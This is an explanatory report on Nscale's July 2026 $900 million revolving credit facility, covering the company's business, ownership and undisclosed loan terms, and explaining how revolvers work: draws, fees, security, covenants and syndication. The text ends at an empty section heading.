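# Nscale's $900 million revolving credit facility

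## What is Nscale, and what did it announce in July 2026?

Nscale is a London company that builds data centers and rents out their computing power to developers of artificial intelligence (AI). On 7 July 2026, it announced that it had closed (signed and brought into force) a $900 million revolving credit facility with a group of banks. A revolving credit facility, or revolver, lets a company borrow, repay and borrow again until a set date. The banks have committed to lend Nscale up to $900 million at any one time, but Nscale did not necessarily receive any of it that day.

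Nscale (2026) said in its press release that the facility was meant to speed up "its AI data center build-out and capital deployment" in the US, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. "Capital deployment" could cover almost any large outlay, from chips to land to a stake in another company, and Nscale named no site, supplier or customer connected with the money.

Nscale named twelve banks. Five are American (J.P. Morgan, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and KeyBank), three are Japanese (MUFG, Mizuho and SMBC), two are Canadian (RBC Capital Markets and TD Securities), one is French (Crédit Agricole CIB) and one is German (Deutsche Bank). None is British, although Nscale is. Banks that share one loan under one agreement form a syndicate. Nscale introduced its list of syndicate members with the words "This includes", so there may be other lenders it did not name. It also did not say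 how much each bank committed. If the twelve were the only lenders and split the sum evenly, each would have agreed to lend up to $75 million, but syndicates often split loans unevenly.

Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised the lenders, also published a short notice that day, giving the same amount and nearly the same purpose. The only new fact in it is that the facility has an administrative agent, the institution that handles payments and paperwork for the whole syndicate. Milbank did not name the agent.

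The banks committed about 27 times Nscale's 2025 revenue, which was $33.0 million. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) takes the revenue figure from the company's later filing for a stock market listing.

### What Nscale sells

Nscale sells time on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed these chips to draw images on screens, which takes a huge number of small, similar calculations that can run at the same time. Training an AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output improves. Both training and running a model consist mostly of the same kind of calculation, which GPUs do far faster than general-purpose processors. A large model needs thousands of GPUs working together, so in practice a big customer rents a whole cluster, including the chips, the network between them, a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity.

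Companies like Nscale, whose main business is renting out AI chips, are called neoclouds. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out AI chips, but alongside storage, databases, web hosting and other cloud services. These large cloud companies buy computing capacity from neoclouds because demand for AI exceeds what they can build themselves. Microsoft is one of Nscale's main customers.

In a September 2025 announcement of a share sale, Nscale (2025) called itself "the hyperscaler engineered for AI", a term usually used for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. By July 2026, it was calling itself "a full-stack AI cloud platform". A lobbying registration with the U.S. Senate describes it more plainly as a "Neocloud company."

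"Full-stack" refers to the company's main selling point. The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* (August 2026) compares Nscale with rivals such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Together AI, and attributes its case for a higher valuation to its ownership of every layer: power, buildings, chips and software. Much of that was not yet in place in the summer of 2026. At the end of August, Nscale had 55 megawatts of data center capacity running (capacity is usually measured in electrical power), according to Young (2026), in *Nscale founder Josh Payne in line for $350m payout after US float*. Only 7 of those megawatts were in its own data centers, and it rented the other 48, or 87%, from third parties.

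The gap between the capacity Nscale has running and what it has promised is even wider. Deutscher (2026), in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*, counted five working sites, in Ireland, Norway and Portugal, and 11 more in progress. Nscale had installed 25,000 GPUs and listed 461,000 as "active and contracted". Deutscher adds the 461,000 to the 25,000, though the word "active" suggests that the larger number already includes the installed chips. Either way, Nscale had installed less than a tenth of the chips its contracts call for.

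In July 2026, Nscale's best-known customer was Microsoft. A contract with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, followed in August, as did an agreement with the robot maker Figure AI for up to 100,000 GPUs. Dina (2026) reported in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* that Anthropic was Nscale's biggest customer by November. None of this was public when Nscale announced the credit line, so the later contracts are a poor guide to what outsiders could have known about the borrower at the time.

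### Debt, equity and the owners

A company that needs money for chips and buildings can borrow it (debt) or sell part of itself (equity). The company owes a lender interest and repayment on agreed dates, however well or badly it does, and the lender usually has no claim to anything more. A shareholder has no right to get the money back but owns a fraction of whatever the company becomes worth. If the company fails, lenders are paid from what is left before shareholders are.

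Nscale had relied heavily on selling shares to raise money. In March 2026 it raised $2 billion in its Series C (the letter marks the order of a private company's funding rounds), which valued it at $14.6 billion including the new money, according to DealStreetAsia's *Nvidia-backed British AI startup Nscale raises $2b Series C funding*. The buyers therefore got nearly 14% of the company. Selling new shares dilutes existing owners, meaning that they hold a smaller percentage of the company. Had Nscale raised $900 million in July by selling new shares at the March valuation, the buyers would have received about another 6%. The credit line does not itself dilute the owners, but Nscale must repay whatever it draws, with interest.

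Nscale's founder and chief executive is Josh Payne, an Australian who worked in a coal mine and as a manual laborer before setting up a bitcoin company, Arkon Mining, in 2019. Bitcoin miners run specialized computers around the clock to compete for newly issued coins, and electricity is their largest running cost. Mining companies learn to find cheap power and to fill buildings with hot machines, and data center companies need both skills, although the mining computers are of no use for AI. Arkon Mining later became Arkon Energy, which spun out Nscale as a separate company in 2024.

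Nscale has used its present name only since May 2024, which is why press reports in July 2026 described it as two years old. Rijo found in the listing documents that a reorganization in May 2026, two months before the credit announcement, reunited the existing Nscale group and Arkon Energy under a new English parent company, Nscale Limited.

*AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, lists Nscale's main owners based on the same documents. The Norwegian industrial investment company Aker, the investment firm Sandton Capital Partners and a trust linked to Payne each hold more than 5%. Nvidia, which makes Nscale's GPUs, also holds more than 5%, in non-voting shares.

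Aker's investment is the best documented. Aker (2025) told the Oslo stock exchange in September 2025 that it held 9.3% of Nscale on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares that options and similar rights could still create. It paid with $285 million in cash and land, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). Aker also owned half of a joint venture with Nscale at Narvik, in northern Norway, and could exchange that half for more Nscale shares at a stock market listing.

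Nvidia owns part of Nscale, supplies the chips Nscale depends on, and is also a customer. Young reports a $1.2 billion contract under which Nscale provides computing capacity to Nvidia. Because money can pass between the two companies in both directions, Nvidia's support is harder to interpret than that of an investor that has no other business with Nscale.

### What the announcement left out

Nscale published almost nothing about the terms of the loan. The release omits the interest rate, the length of the commitment and the maturity date, by which Nscale must repay everything. Nscale announced on 7 July that it had closed the facility, but did not give the date of signing.

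Nscale also did not disclose whether the loan is secured, which would let the twelve banks seize particular assets if it failed to pay. This matters to other lenders, who were already financing some of Nscale's chips, because a GPU pledged to one lender is worth much less as collateral to the next. Nscale did not say how much it had drawn either, so its debts might have grown that week by anything from zero to $900 million.

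Private companies seldom publish such terms, so the omission is not in itself a sign of trouble. Nscale disclosed some of them later, but in July readers had little with which to check the company's interpretation of the deal. Payne, the chief executive, said that it "reflects real institutional confidence in our platform, capital structure, and team". He was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Nscale had submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents in February. The release quotes no banker. By signing, the banks showed that they would lend to Nscale on some terms, but a bank can also lend to a borrower it has doubts about if the security is good enough or the price high enough. How much confidence the deal shows depends on its terms and on what else the banks stood to gain.

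### How the press covered it

Most of the coverage restated the press release. StorageNewsletter's *Nscale Closes a $900 Million Revolving Credit Facility* (2026) is labeled as an edited press release. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV* restates the announcement alongside separate news of Nscale's joint venture with the Norwegian energy group Nordkraft to run the Narvik site. PYMNTS's *NScale Lands $900 Million Credit Facility for Global AI Infrastructure Push* adds a list of earlier funding rounds, starting with $155 million in December 2024. UKTN's *London hyperscaler Nscale secures £670m credit facility* adds a conversion into sterling, £672.3 million, and a sentence on how a revolver differs from a lump-sum loan.

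Two outlets provided more analysis. The Next Web's *Nscale closes a $900m revolving credit facility to fund its data-centre build-out* noted that the price, length, maturity date, security and amount drawn were all undisclosed. It argued that companies usually assemble such a group of banks once they are well established, and called the group "arguably the real signal". It also said the loan was appealing because a data center builder must commit to chips, power and construction long before any rent comes in. These are sensible interpretations by the reporter, but the article cites no lender to support them. The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $900 Million Credit Line to Fund AI Data Center Expansion* also noted that the maturity, price and collateral were undisclosed, and said investors were increasingly asking whether the data centers that companies announce become working ones.

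Some outlets changed details of Nscale's announcement. PYMNTS kept Nscale's word "including" before the banks' names, but The Next Web wrote of "a dozen banks" and The Energy Mag of a facility "syndicated among" the twelve, as if the list were complete. BTW Media named six of them and then described the loan as coming from "six global banks". It also wrote, as its own assessment, that the deal signals "growing institutional confidence" in the sector. That assessment is hardly independent, since its wording is very close to Payne's and BTW Media offers no evidence for it beyond the deal itself.

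In August, The Next Web made a more consequential mistake in its article on Nscale's planned listing, counting the $900 million facility as part of "a great deal of debt" behind the company. A credit facility becomes debt only when the borrower draws on it, and Nscale did not say in its July announcement whether it had drawn anything.

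## How does a revolving credit facility work, and what does it cost?

A revolving credit facility gives a company the option to borrow. The company pays the banks a small fee for keeping money available, and pays interest only on what it borrows. *Contingent Credit Under Stress* (Acharya, Jager and Steffen, 2023) calculated that US companies had drawn an average of only 17% of their committed credit between 2005 and 2022. Companies with weak credit ratings drew about twice as large a share as those with strong ones.

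### From commitment to first draw

The borrower first appoints one or more banks as arrangers, which negotiate the main terms and recruit the other lenders. According to the Loan Market Association's *Guide to Syndicated Loans & Leveraged Finance Transactions* (2013), a handbook from the trade body for lenders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, arrangers may underwrite the whole loan, which means they must lend any part that nobody else takes. If they promise only their best efforts to find lenders, the borrower may end up with less than it asked for.

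Each bank is responsible only for its own commitment. If twelve banks had equal shares of a $900 million facility, each would lend $25 million of a $300 million draw. If one bank failed to pay, the other eleven would not have to cover its share, and the borrower would receive $275 million.

Signing the agreement binds both sides, but the borrower cannot draw money until it delivers the documents listed as conditions precedent. These usually include board approvals, legal opinions and, for a secured loan, the papers that pledge the collateral. The facility closes when the administrative agent has received them all.

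*The Loan Covenant Channel* (Chodorow-Reich and Falato, 2020) explains that a lender cannot withdraw a commitment before maturity unless the borrower breaches a covenant or misses a payment, or something unusual happens. But each draw also has conditions. The borrower normally has to confirm that it is not in default, and the statements it made about its business when it signed must still be true. If a bank turns down a valid request, both the borrower and the other lenders could sue it, according to BARBRI's *Structuring Revolving Credit Facilities* (2024), a course outline for lawyers.

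To draw, the borrower sends the agent a request stating the amount, date and length of the loan. The request may be irrevocable, as it is in HSBC's standard contract, *Revolving Credit Facility Terms*. The usual notice for a US loan at the ordinary market rate was three business days, according to two lawyers who compared American and English contracts in LMA News (2018). A borrower that needed the money sooner could get it within a day at a higher rate, then switch to the ordinary rate three days later. Some revolvers also include a swingline, a small same-day loan that the borrower repays within about five days.

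### Repayment, redrawing and maturity

Each draw is a separate short loan with its own interest period, usually one, three or six months. At the end of the period the borrower repays the loan, which frees the same amount for another draw. The agent resets the rate when a new period begins. Unlike with a revolving facility, a borrower cannot reborrow what it has repaid on a delayed draw term loan.

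A borrower that still needs the money when a loan falls due can repay it with a new loan taken out the same day. The Loan Market Association calls the new loan a rollover loan if it is in the same currency as the old one and no larger. The conditions for a rollover loan are usually easier to meet than those for new borrowing, presumably because the banks' exposure does not grow. Repaying in the middle of an interest period can cost extra, because the borrower may have to compensate the banks for funding they arranged for the full period.

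A company can keep a three-month loan for years by repeatedly rolling it over. Some lenders prevent this with a clean-down clause that requires the borrower to reduce its loans to zero, or to an agreed level, for a set number of consecutive days each year. The clause suits a company that borrows to pay suppliers while it waits for customers to pay, but a company that had spent its revolver on buildings would have to find the cash elsewhere every year.

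A revolver usually lasts three to five years, according to LexisNexis, the legal publisher. Companies with strong credit ratings often take one for only 364 days. PitchBook's *Leveraged Loan Primer* explains that banks charge a lower fee for a 364-day revolver because they must hold more capital against the undrawn part of a commitment that lasts longer than a year.

Many agreements let the borrower ask for an extension, or for a higher limit through a feature called an accordion. Each bank can refuse either request, and the borrower may then look for another bank to replace it. On the final maturity date, the commitments end and all outstanding loans fall due. A company that has spent the money on long-lived assets will probably have to borrow again or raise money from shareholders to repay the loans.

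### Letters of credit

A company can also use up a revolver without borrowing cash. Suppose a power company will build a data center's grid connection only if someone guarantees payment. The data center company can ask one of its banks for a letter of credit, which is the bank's promise to pay the power company a stated sum when the power company presents the agreed documents. If the power company claims the money, the bank pays and the data center company must reimburse the bank. If the data center company cannot, the other banks in the syndicate share the loss.

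A letter of credit counts toward the limit because the banks bear this risk from the day they issue it. A model contract clause in Law Insider's *The Revolving Facility Commitment Sample Clauses* caps the total of each lender's loans and its share of the letters of credit at that lender's commitment. A company with a $900 million limit, $300 million of loans and $200 million of letters of credit can draw only another $400 million, not the $600 million that its loans alone would suggest.

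### What a revolver costs

Interest on the drawn part of the facility is charged at a reference rate plus a margin for the borrower's risk. The reference rate follows the market, and for dollar loans it is usually SOFR, the cost of borrowing overnight against US government debt. SOFR was 4.02% on 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SOFR at 4.02%; January 2027 Hike Priced at 59.5%* (2026). That was just above the target range of 3.75% to 4%, which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had left unchanged in October, according to Gioino's *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms* (2026). On the undrawn part, the borrower pays a commitment fee instead of interest.

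Cost = drawn amount × (reference rate + margin) × days/360 + undrawn amount × commitment fee × days/360 + upfront fees

Calculating daily interest by dividing the annual rate by 360 makes a loan slightly more expensive than the quoted rate suggests. At a quoted rate of 6.5%, a borrower pays about 6.59% over a 365-day year.

The figures in this example are assumptions, not Nscale's terms. A company has a $900 million limit and draws $300 million for 90 days. The reference rate is 4%, the margin is 2.5% and the commitment fee is 0.375%. Interest on the drawn amount is $300 million × 6.5% × 90/360, or $4.875 million. The commitment fee on the undrawn amount is $600 million × 0.375% × 90/360, or $0.5625 million. The table compares these costs with those of an undrawn facility and a fully drawn one.

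| Amount drawn for 90 days | Interest | Commitment fee | Total before upfront fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0.844 million | $0.844 million |
| $300 million | $4.875 million | $0.5625 million | $5.4375 million |
| $900 million | $14.625 million | $0 | $14.625 million |

A one-percentage-point rise in the reference rate would add $0.75 million in interest to the cost in the middle row. The commitment fee would stay the same because it does not depend on that rate.

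The assumed margin and fee match those of a three-year, $150 million revolver that Meredith, an American media company, agreed in 2010. Meredith paid 2.5% over LIBOR, the benchmark that SOFR has since replaced, and a fee of 0.375% on undrawn money. *The Total Costs of Corporate Borrowing in the Loan Market* (Berg, Saunders and Steffen, 2015) uses the contract to show how much a quoted margin leaves out. Meredith also paid 0.5% of the whole commitment upfront. On $900 million that would be $4.5 million, payable even if the company never borrowed. Spread over three years, it adds about $375,000 to each 90-day period. With both fees included, the company in the example would pay the equivalent of 7.75% a year on the $300 million it had borrowed, rather than 6.5%.

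Some contracts add a utilization fee once the borrower has drawn more than a set share of the limit, often 30% or 50%. The fee then applies to everything drawn, and Berg and colleagues put the average at 0.12%. The company in the example has drawn a third of its limit, so with a 30% threshold it would pay another $90,000 over the 90 days.

Banks charge all these fees because a credit line gives the borrower an option. Banks set the margin at signing, but the borrower decides when to draw, and it gains most from drawing when a new loan elsewhere would cost more, often after its own prospects have worsened. Berg and colleagues found that companies whose share prices had done worst drew the most, and that banks charged higher upfront and undrawn fees to companies with more volatile profits or share prices. Banks may also learn something about a borrower from its choice of fees, since a company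 that expects not to use its line should prefer a low commitment fee and a high margin. The evidence for this is weaker. Companies with the lowest undrawn fees relative to their drawn rates used 29% of their lines on average, compared with 32% for those with the highest.

Outsiders often cannot work out the full price of a credit line even when they have the contract, because banks and borrowers commonly put the size of the upfront fee in a separate, private letter. In a commercial loan database, Acharya and colleagues found a commitment fee in about 76% of credit lines and an upfront fee in only 17%. The figure for upfront fees is almost certainly too low. When Berg and colleagues checked a random sample of 1,000 loans against company filings, 77% of the contracts showed that an upfront fee existed without giving its size.

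Prices also depend on how willing banks are to lend. In the Federal Reserve's April 2026 survey, more banks reported raising the premium on riskier business loans during the first quarter than lowering it, and more reported tightening covenants than loosening them. For large companies, though, more banks reported cutting the cost of credit lines than raising it.

### Security and borrowing bases

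If a borrower fails to pay, secured lenders can take the collateral, while unsecured lenders share a general claim on whatever is left. Companies with strong credit ratings can often borrow without collateral, but LCD's *Leveraged Loan Primer* (2021), a guide from a loan market data service, reports that virtually all loans to companies with weaker ratings are secured.

How well collateral protects lenders depends partly on which company in a group owns the assets. Sometimes the parent company borrows, but its subsidiaries own everything of value. The parent can then pledge its shares in the subsidiaries, which gives the lenders control of them after a default. Those shares are worth only what remains after the subsidiaries pay their own creditors, so lenders usually ask the subsidiaries to guarantee the loan as well. Unsecured lenders often get a negative pledge, which is the borrower's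 promise not to offer its assets as collateral to anyone else.

Some revolvers have a second limit, called a borrowing base, that changes with the value of certain assets. The company can borrow only a set percentage of that value, even if the banks have committed more. LCD gives a common rule of 80% of receivables (customers' unpaid bills) and 50% of inventory. Under a $900 million commitment, a company with $400 million of receivables and $100 million of inventory could then borrow $320 million plus $50 million, or $370 million. If falling sales halved its receivables, the limit would drop to $210 million, and the company would normally have to repay anything it had drawn above that.

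This formula works poorly for a young company that is still building, though it suits a wholesaler. Even if Nscale had billed all $33.0 million of its 2025 revenue on one day, the 80% rule would have let it borrow only about $26 million. Lenders sometimes accept equipment or property in a borrowing base, but a used chip is harder to value than an unpaid bill from a large customer.

### Covenants

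The simplest covenants are routine duties, such as sending the banks audited accounts, paying taxes and keeping insurance in force. Others restrict further borrowing, acquisitions, asset sales and dividends. These restrictions usually have exceptions, called baskets, that allow each activity up to a set amount.

Financial covenants set a minimum or maximum for some measure of the company's health. The most common leverage covenant caps debt as a multiple of EBITDA, which is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. A company with $1.5 billion of debt and $500 million of EBITDA has a ratio of 3. If EBITDA falls to $400 million, the ratio rises to 3.75, and the company can breach its covenant without borrowing more.

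A company with negative EBITDA cannot pass such a test at any level of debt, so its lenders need another measure. One is minimum liquidity, an amount of cash the company must always have on hand. Agreements differ on whether undrawn credit counts toward it. The covenant gives lenders a warning before the money runs out, but it also limits how the company can use its cash. A company that must keep $100 million in the bank cannot spend any of that money, even on interest owed to the lenders, without a breach.

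Covenants also differ in when the banks check them. Under a maintenance covenant, the company must pass the test at regular intervals, typically every quarter in the US. An incurrence covenant applies only when the company takes a specific step, such as taking on new debt. Most large loans that banks sell to investment funds no longer have maintenance covenants. *Private Credit Markets (2026)*, a survey of research on lending, finds that revolvers almost always kept them, because a lender that may have to lend more later needs to watch the borrower more closely.

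A middle form, the springing covenant, takes effect only once the company has drawn more than a certain share of the line. Euromoney's *RCFs*, an article from the 2020 crisis, suggested that many borrowers had given these clauses little thought when they signed because they never expected to draw that much.

### What happens after a breach

A breach puts the borrower in default even if it has made every payment on time. The borrower can no longer confirm that it is free of default, so it cannot make new draws. The lenders then vote on what to do, with votes weighted by each lender's total commitment, drawn and undrawn. LMA News gives the usual threshold as more than half in the US and two-thirds in Europe. In a US syndicate of twelve lenders with equal commitments, seven could decide for all twelve.

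Chodorow-Reich and Falato use the credit line of Lifetime Brands, an American housewares company, to show how much power the vote carries. The company's senior secured debt could not exceed three times its EBITDA, which had to be at least four times its interest bill. After a breach, the lenders could choose to cancel the whole commitment and demand immediate repayment of everything the company had drawn.

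Lenders seldom go that far, because forcing a company into bankruptcy may leave them with less. More often they agree to a waiver in return for concessions. LCD lists the usual ones as a fee, a higher margin, a partial repayment or additional collateral. UB Greensfelder's *Resolving Financial Covenant Defaults in Revolving Lines of Credit*, a law firm's guide for borrowers, adds that lenders may loosen a ratio for a few quarters or replace it with a liquidity test, while reducing the assets that count toward the borrowing base. Some agreements also allow an equity cure, in which the owners put in new money to fix the breach.

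Lifetime Brands went through several of these steps. Its lenders relaxed the covenants in March 2008 and again in September, as the company expected its sales to fall. It still breached one of the new covenants in December. In March 2009, the lenders changed the terms again and lowered the maximum the company could borrow, two years before the credit line was due to expire.

Covenant breaches are common, though estimates vary. Chodorow-Reich and Falato, using confidential records of US bank supervisors, found that about a quarter of loans breached a covenant in a normal year and a third did in 2008 and 2009. *Private Credit Markets* summarizes research on companies that report publicly, which puts the figure at 10% to 20% of firms a year. Much of the gap comes from disclosure, because a US company need not report a breach if its lenders waive it before the reporting period ends. When Chodorow-Reich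 and Falato left out loans with waivers, their figure for normal years fell from 25% to 9%, so most breaches end in negotiations that are not made public.

### Why a line can be unavailable when it is needed most

A company most wants its credit line when sales have dropped or other lenders have pulled out. By then it will probably also have breached a covenant, had its borrowing base shrink or found that its earlier statements to the banks are no longer true. One of those statements is often that the business has suffered no "material adverse change", a phrase vague enough to dispute. A company therefore needs healthy cash flow to keep the line open, which is why Acharya and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies, do not treat a credit line as a full substitute for cash.

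Some companies draw early for this reason. In the example above, drawing the remaining $600 million for 90 days would add about $9.2 million in costs. If the company kept the money in an account paying 4%, it would earn $6 million, so drawing early would cost roughly $3.2 million overall. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, listed US companies drew more than $300 billion in three weeks.

Creditflux's *Lenders look at MAC clauses amid revolver demand* (2020) reported in early April that lenders had so far met requests to draw on revolvers, although a material adverse change clause might give them grounds to resist. However, research that Acharya and colleagues discuss found that small companies could not draw as freely as large ones, because banks used their discretion to hold back.

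The bank's own financial health also matters. Chodorow-Reich and Falato studied companies that breached covenants during the 2008–09 crisis and found that the least healthy banks were over 20 percentage points more likely than the healthiest to cut the borrower's credit. Companies do not choose their banks at random, so part of the difference could be because the less healthy banks had weaker borrowers. But those banks did not cut long-term credit to companies that had kept their covenants, which suggests that the breach allowed them to make the cuts.

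A company's other lenders can also affect its access to credit lines. Acharya, Gopal and Steffen (2025) found in *Fragile Financing?* that banks gave smaller and more expensive credit lines to companies that relied on investment funds and other nonbank lenders for their term loans. Companies with only nonbank term loans paid about 0.47 percentage points more on the money they drew than companies with only bank loans. This is probably because nonbank lenders tend to withdraw in bad times, and their borrowers then turn to the banks all at once.

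The car parts maker First Brands, for example, tried to refinance $6.2 billion of debt in July 2025, and its nonbank lenders refused. When it then tried to draw on its remaining $250 million credit line, Bank of America, the line's agent, in effect declared a default on the $133 million already drawn and took control of the company's incoming cash. First Brands filed for bankruptcy in September.

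## What terms did Nscale get, and how do they compare with other AI cloud companies' credit lines?

The July announcements gave the size of Nscale's credit line but no other terms, so readers can't tell from them whether Nscale got a better or worse deal than CoreWeave or any other neocloud. The most likely place to find the missing terms is Nscale's Form S-1, which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Nscale filed it on 18 September 2026 and amended it on 12 November. US rules require a company to describe its significant borrowings in the form and usually to attach its most important contracts.

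The missing terms could greatly affect the cost. Each percentage point of margin would cost Nscale about $9.1 million a year if it drew the full $900 million, and each 0.125 percentage points of commitment fee would cost about $1.1 million a year if it drew nothing. Knowing which banks are lending doesn't help estimate the margin or the fee, because the same bank charges strong and weak borrowers very different rates.

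Nscale withheld terms in July, as it had in May, when it announced a loan for its Norwegian site without disclosing the length, price or covenants (The Next Web, 2026).

### The borrower and the lenders' lawyers

Neither announcement names the company in the Nscale group that signed as borrower. The candidates include Nscale Limited, the group's parent since May, and the two companies that Rijo lists below it, Nscale Global Holdings and Arkon Energy. Which company signed affects how much the lenders could recover if Nscale failed.

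Suppose a subsidiary owns chips worth $1 billion and owes $800 million to its own lenders. A bank lends to the parent and takes the subsidiary's shares as security, but gets no guarantee from the subsidiary. The bank then has a claim on the $200 million left after the subsidiary's lenders are repaid. If the chips lose a fifth of their value, the bank's claim is worth nothing, while the subsidiary's lenders can still recover their full $800 million.

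Milbank, the lenders' law firm, said its team was led by Benjamin Sayagh, a New York partner in leveraged finance (lending to companies with a lot of debt or weaker credit), and Jaime Ramirez, a partner in project and infrastructure finance. Their specialties would suit a company-wide loan that had to fit around loans for individual sites, but a law firm's staffing is weak evidence of a contract's terms. Sayagh's location also suggests that the contract is under New York law. If so, lenders holding more than half of the commitments could probably make most decisions after a breach.

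In February, Milbank (2026) announced that it had advised Nscale on a $1.4 billion delayed draw term loan, which Nscale takes in stages to buy GPUs for sites in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK. Ramirez led that team too. By July he was working for the revolver's lenders, so they had a lawyer who knew at least one of the earlier loans their contract would have to accommodate. Rijo also lists Milbank as counsel to the banks selling Nscale's shares in the planned listing.

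### Is the facility secured?

Nscale described two other loans much more fully than the revolver. On 31 August, it announced delayed draw term loans of up to $1.85 billion for a campus in Ward County, Texas, and up to $1.2 billion for a site in Madison, North Carolina (Nscale, 2026). It said both were "senior secured" and had investment-grade ratings, which agencies give to debt they consider relatively unlikely to default. Nscale had mentioned neither security nor a rating when it announced the revolver.

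The revolver probably did not have an investment-grade rating in July, because Nscale would have had good reason to advertise one. Nscale also did not say whether the revolver is secured, but it had less reason to advertise that, so the omission is poor evidence that the revolver is unsecured. As LCD's figures showed, nearly all loans to companies with weaker credit ratings are secured. If lenders treated Nscale as such a company, they probably asked for collateral. This is an inference from the wider market, not a documented term.

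The UK's public register of companies offers one way to check. When a UK company gives a lender security over its assets, it normally registers a charge, a public record of the lender's claim. In April 2026, the entry for Companies House's *NSCALE GLOBAL HOLDINGS LIMITED* listed four:

| Charge created | Lender or security agent | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | Af Realizations | Satisfied, October 2025 |
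| 12 May 2025 | Sandton Capital | Satisfied, October 2025 |
| 12 June 2025 | Macquarie Bank | Outstanding |
| 1 August 2025 | Sandton Capital | Satisfied, October 2025 |

None of these charges secures the revolver. The newest dates from 11 months before the facility closed, and all are in the names of other lenders. One of those lenders to the group, Sandton, is also one of Nscale's main shareholders. The two charges from May 2025 covered the company's intellectual property. Nscale cleared the Sandton and Af Realizations charges about a month after it announced its $1.1 billion share sale, so it may have used some of that money to repay the debts they secured.

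Macquarie's charge includes a fixed charge, which ties particular assets to the debt and limits the company's ability to sell them. If the charge was still in place in July and the revolver's lenders took security over the same assets, Macquarie would normally be paid first unless the lenders agreed otherwise.

The April entry cannot show what security, if any, Nscale gave in July. A UK company has 21 days to register a new charge, so one created on 7 July would have been due by 28 July. A lender has good reason to meet the deadline, because an unregistered charge does not hold against other creditors if the company fails. But an empty UK register would not prove that the revolver was unsecured, since Nscale's American or Norwegian subsidiaries could have pledged assets under local law.

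### How much has Nscale drawn?

Nscale's total debt rose from $137.4 million at the end of June, a week before the facility closed, to about $5.5 billion at the end of September. EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026) gives the September total without a separate amount for the revolver.

The $5.5 billion total could include all, some or none of the $900 million revolver. The February loan and the two August loans allowed Nscale to borrow up to $4.45 billion in total. Nscale also agreed more than $3 billion of convertible financing in September, of which $1 billion from Nvidia was not due to close until November. Together, these sources could have supplied the whole $5.5 billion without the revolver, or the remaining $4.6 billion or so if Nscale had drawn the revolver in full.

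Nscale's cash balance doesn't show whether it has drawn on the facility either. It held almost $3.6 billion at the end of September, so it may not have needed to draw. But it could also have drawn early as a precaution, and that balance would then include the borrowed money.

### How other AI cloud loans give lenders control

CoreWeave's revolver is the closest equivalent to Nscale's, but comparing the two would require knowing the margin, fee, security and covenants of both. Loans for specific groups of chips are less comparable, but they show what protection lenders to AI cloud companies can obtain.

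One such loan appears in CoreWeave's *Fifth Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2025). The borrower is a subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. IV, and CoreWeave signs as the parent. The contract names a collateral agent, which holds the security for all the lenders, and a depositary bank, which holds accounts connected with the loan. In loans of this kind, customers' payments often go into such accounts first, and the parent receives only what remains after the subsidiary has paid its running costs and its lenders. This arrangement lets lenders stop cash from leaving the subsidiary well before it misses a payment.

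Milbank's notice on the Nscale revolver lists an administrative agent but no collateral agent. This is weak evidence about whether the loan is secured, because one institution can do both jobs, as U.S. Bank Trust Company does for the CoreWeave loan. Loan terms can also change after signing, and CoreWeave and its lenders had agreed to a fifth amendment by September 2025.

Lenders to AI chip projects also require either a customer's contract to buy the computing power or a guarantee from a large cloud company with an investment-grade rating, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. If the revolver does not tie draws to particular customers, Nscale could use the money more freely than it could a chip loan. The banks would then depend more on the health of the whole company and have more reason to insist on company-wide covenants, such as a minimum amount of cash.

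## Why would twelve banks lend to a two-year-old company that loses money?

A bank can lend to an unprofitable company if it expects the company to have cash when the loan falls due. That cash can come from customers, new shareholders or another lender. Nscale lost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026, but it had raised $2 billion from investors in March and was preparing to raise more on the stock market. Banks could therefore expect Nscale to repay them long before they expected it to make a profit. They could also expect to earn large fees from helping it raise more money.

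### How banks share a loan

Syndication starts when a company agrees outline terms with its arrangers. The arrangers put together a confidential pack of accounts, forecasts and contract details, and invite other banks to join. Each bank's credit committee decides whether to take part and how much to offer.

If the offers exceed the target, the arrangers and the company scale them back. For example, if twelve banks each offered $100 million toward a $900 million facility, the offers would total $1.2 billion. The arrangers could cut every bank to $75 million, or they could let favored banks keep their full $100 million and cut the others by more. Banks that commit more usually receive a larger upfront fee and a more senior title.

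After signing, the administrative agent also records each bank's share of the facility. A bank can usually sell its share, often with the borrower's consent, so Nscale's lenders may change over time.

The bank that designs a loan may leave others to recruit the lenders. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Nscale on a $790 million loan for its data center at Narvik, lists Goldman Sachs International as the sole structuring lead. ABN AMRO, DNB and Nordea were the bookrunners, which record lenders' offers. They also arranged the loan, along with the bank SEB and Norway's state export credit agency. Nscale did not give the banks' titles for the July revolver. It listed J.P. Morgan first, which is a common but not certain sign of the lead bank.

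Sharing a loan limits what any one bank can lose. Suppose Nscale drew the full $900 million and failed, and the lenders recovered 40% of their money. The total loss would be $540 million, or $45 million for each of twelve equal lenders. Sharing the loan does not make failure less likely, though, and it gives little protection against an industry-wide slump if the same banks also lend to Nscale's competitors.

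The banks' actual shares of the facility would help show whose judgment it reflects, but they would have to come from the credit agreement or the banks themselves. Sufi (2007), in *Information Asymmetry and Financing Arrangements*, found that lead banks kept a larger part of a loan, and formed more concentrated syndicates, when the borrower needed closer investigation and monitoring. A young company with a short financial record is that kind of borrower. If J.P. Morgan had committed $250 million and several others $25 million each, the facility would mostly reflect J.P. Morgan's judgment of Nscale.

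### Could the loan pay for itself?

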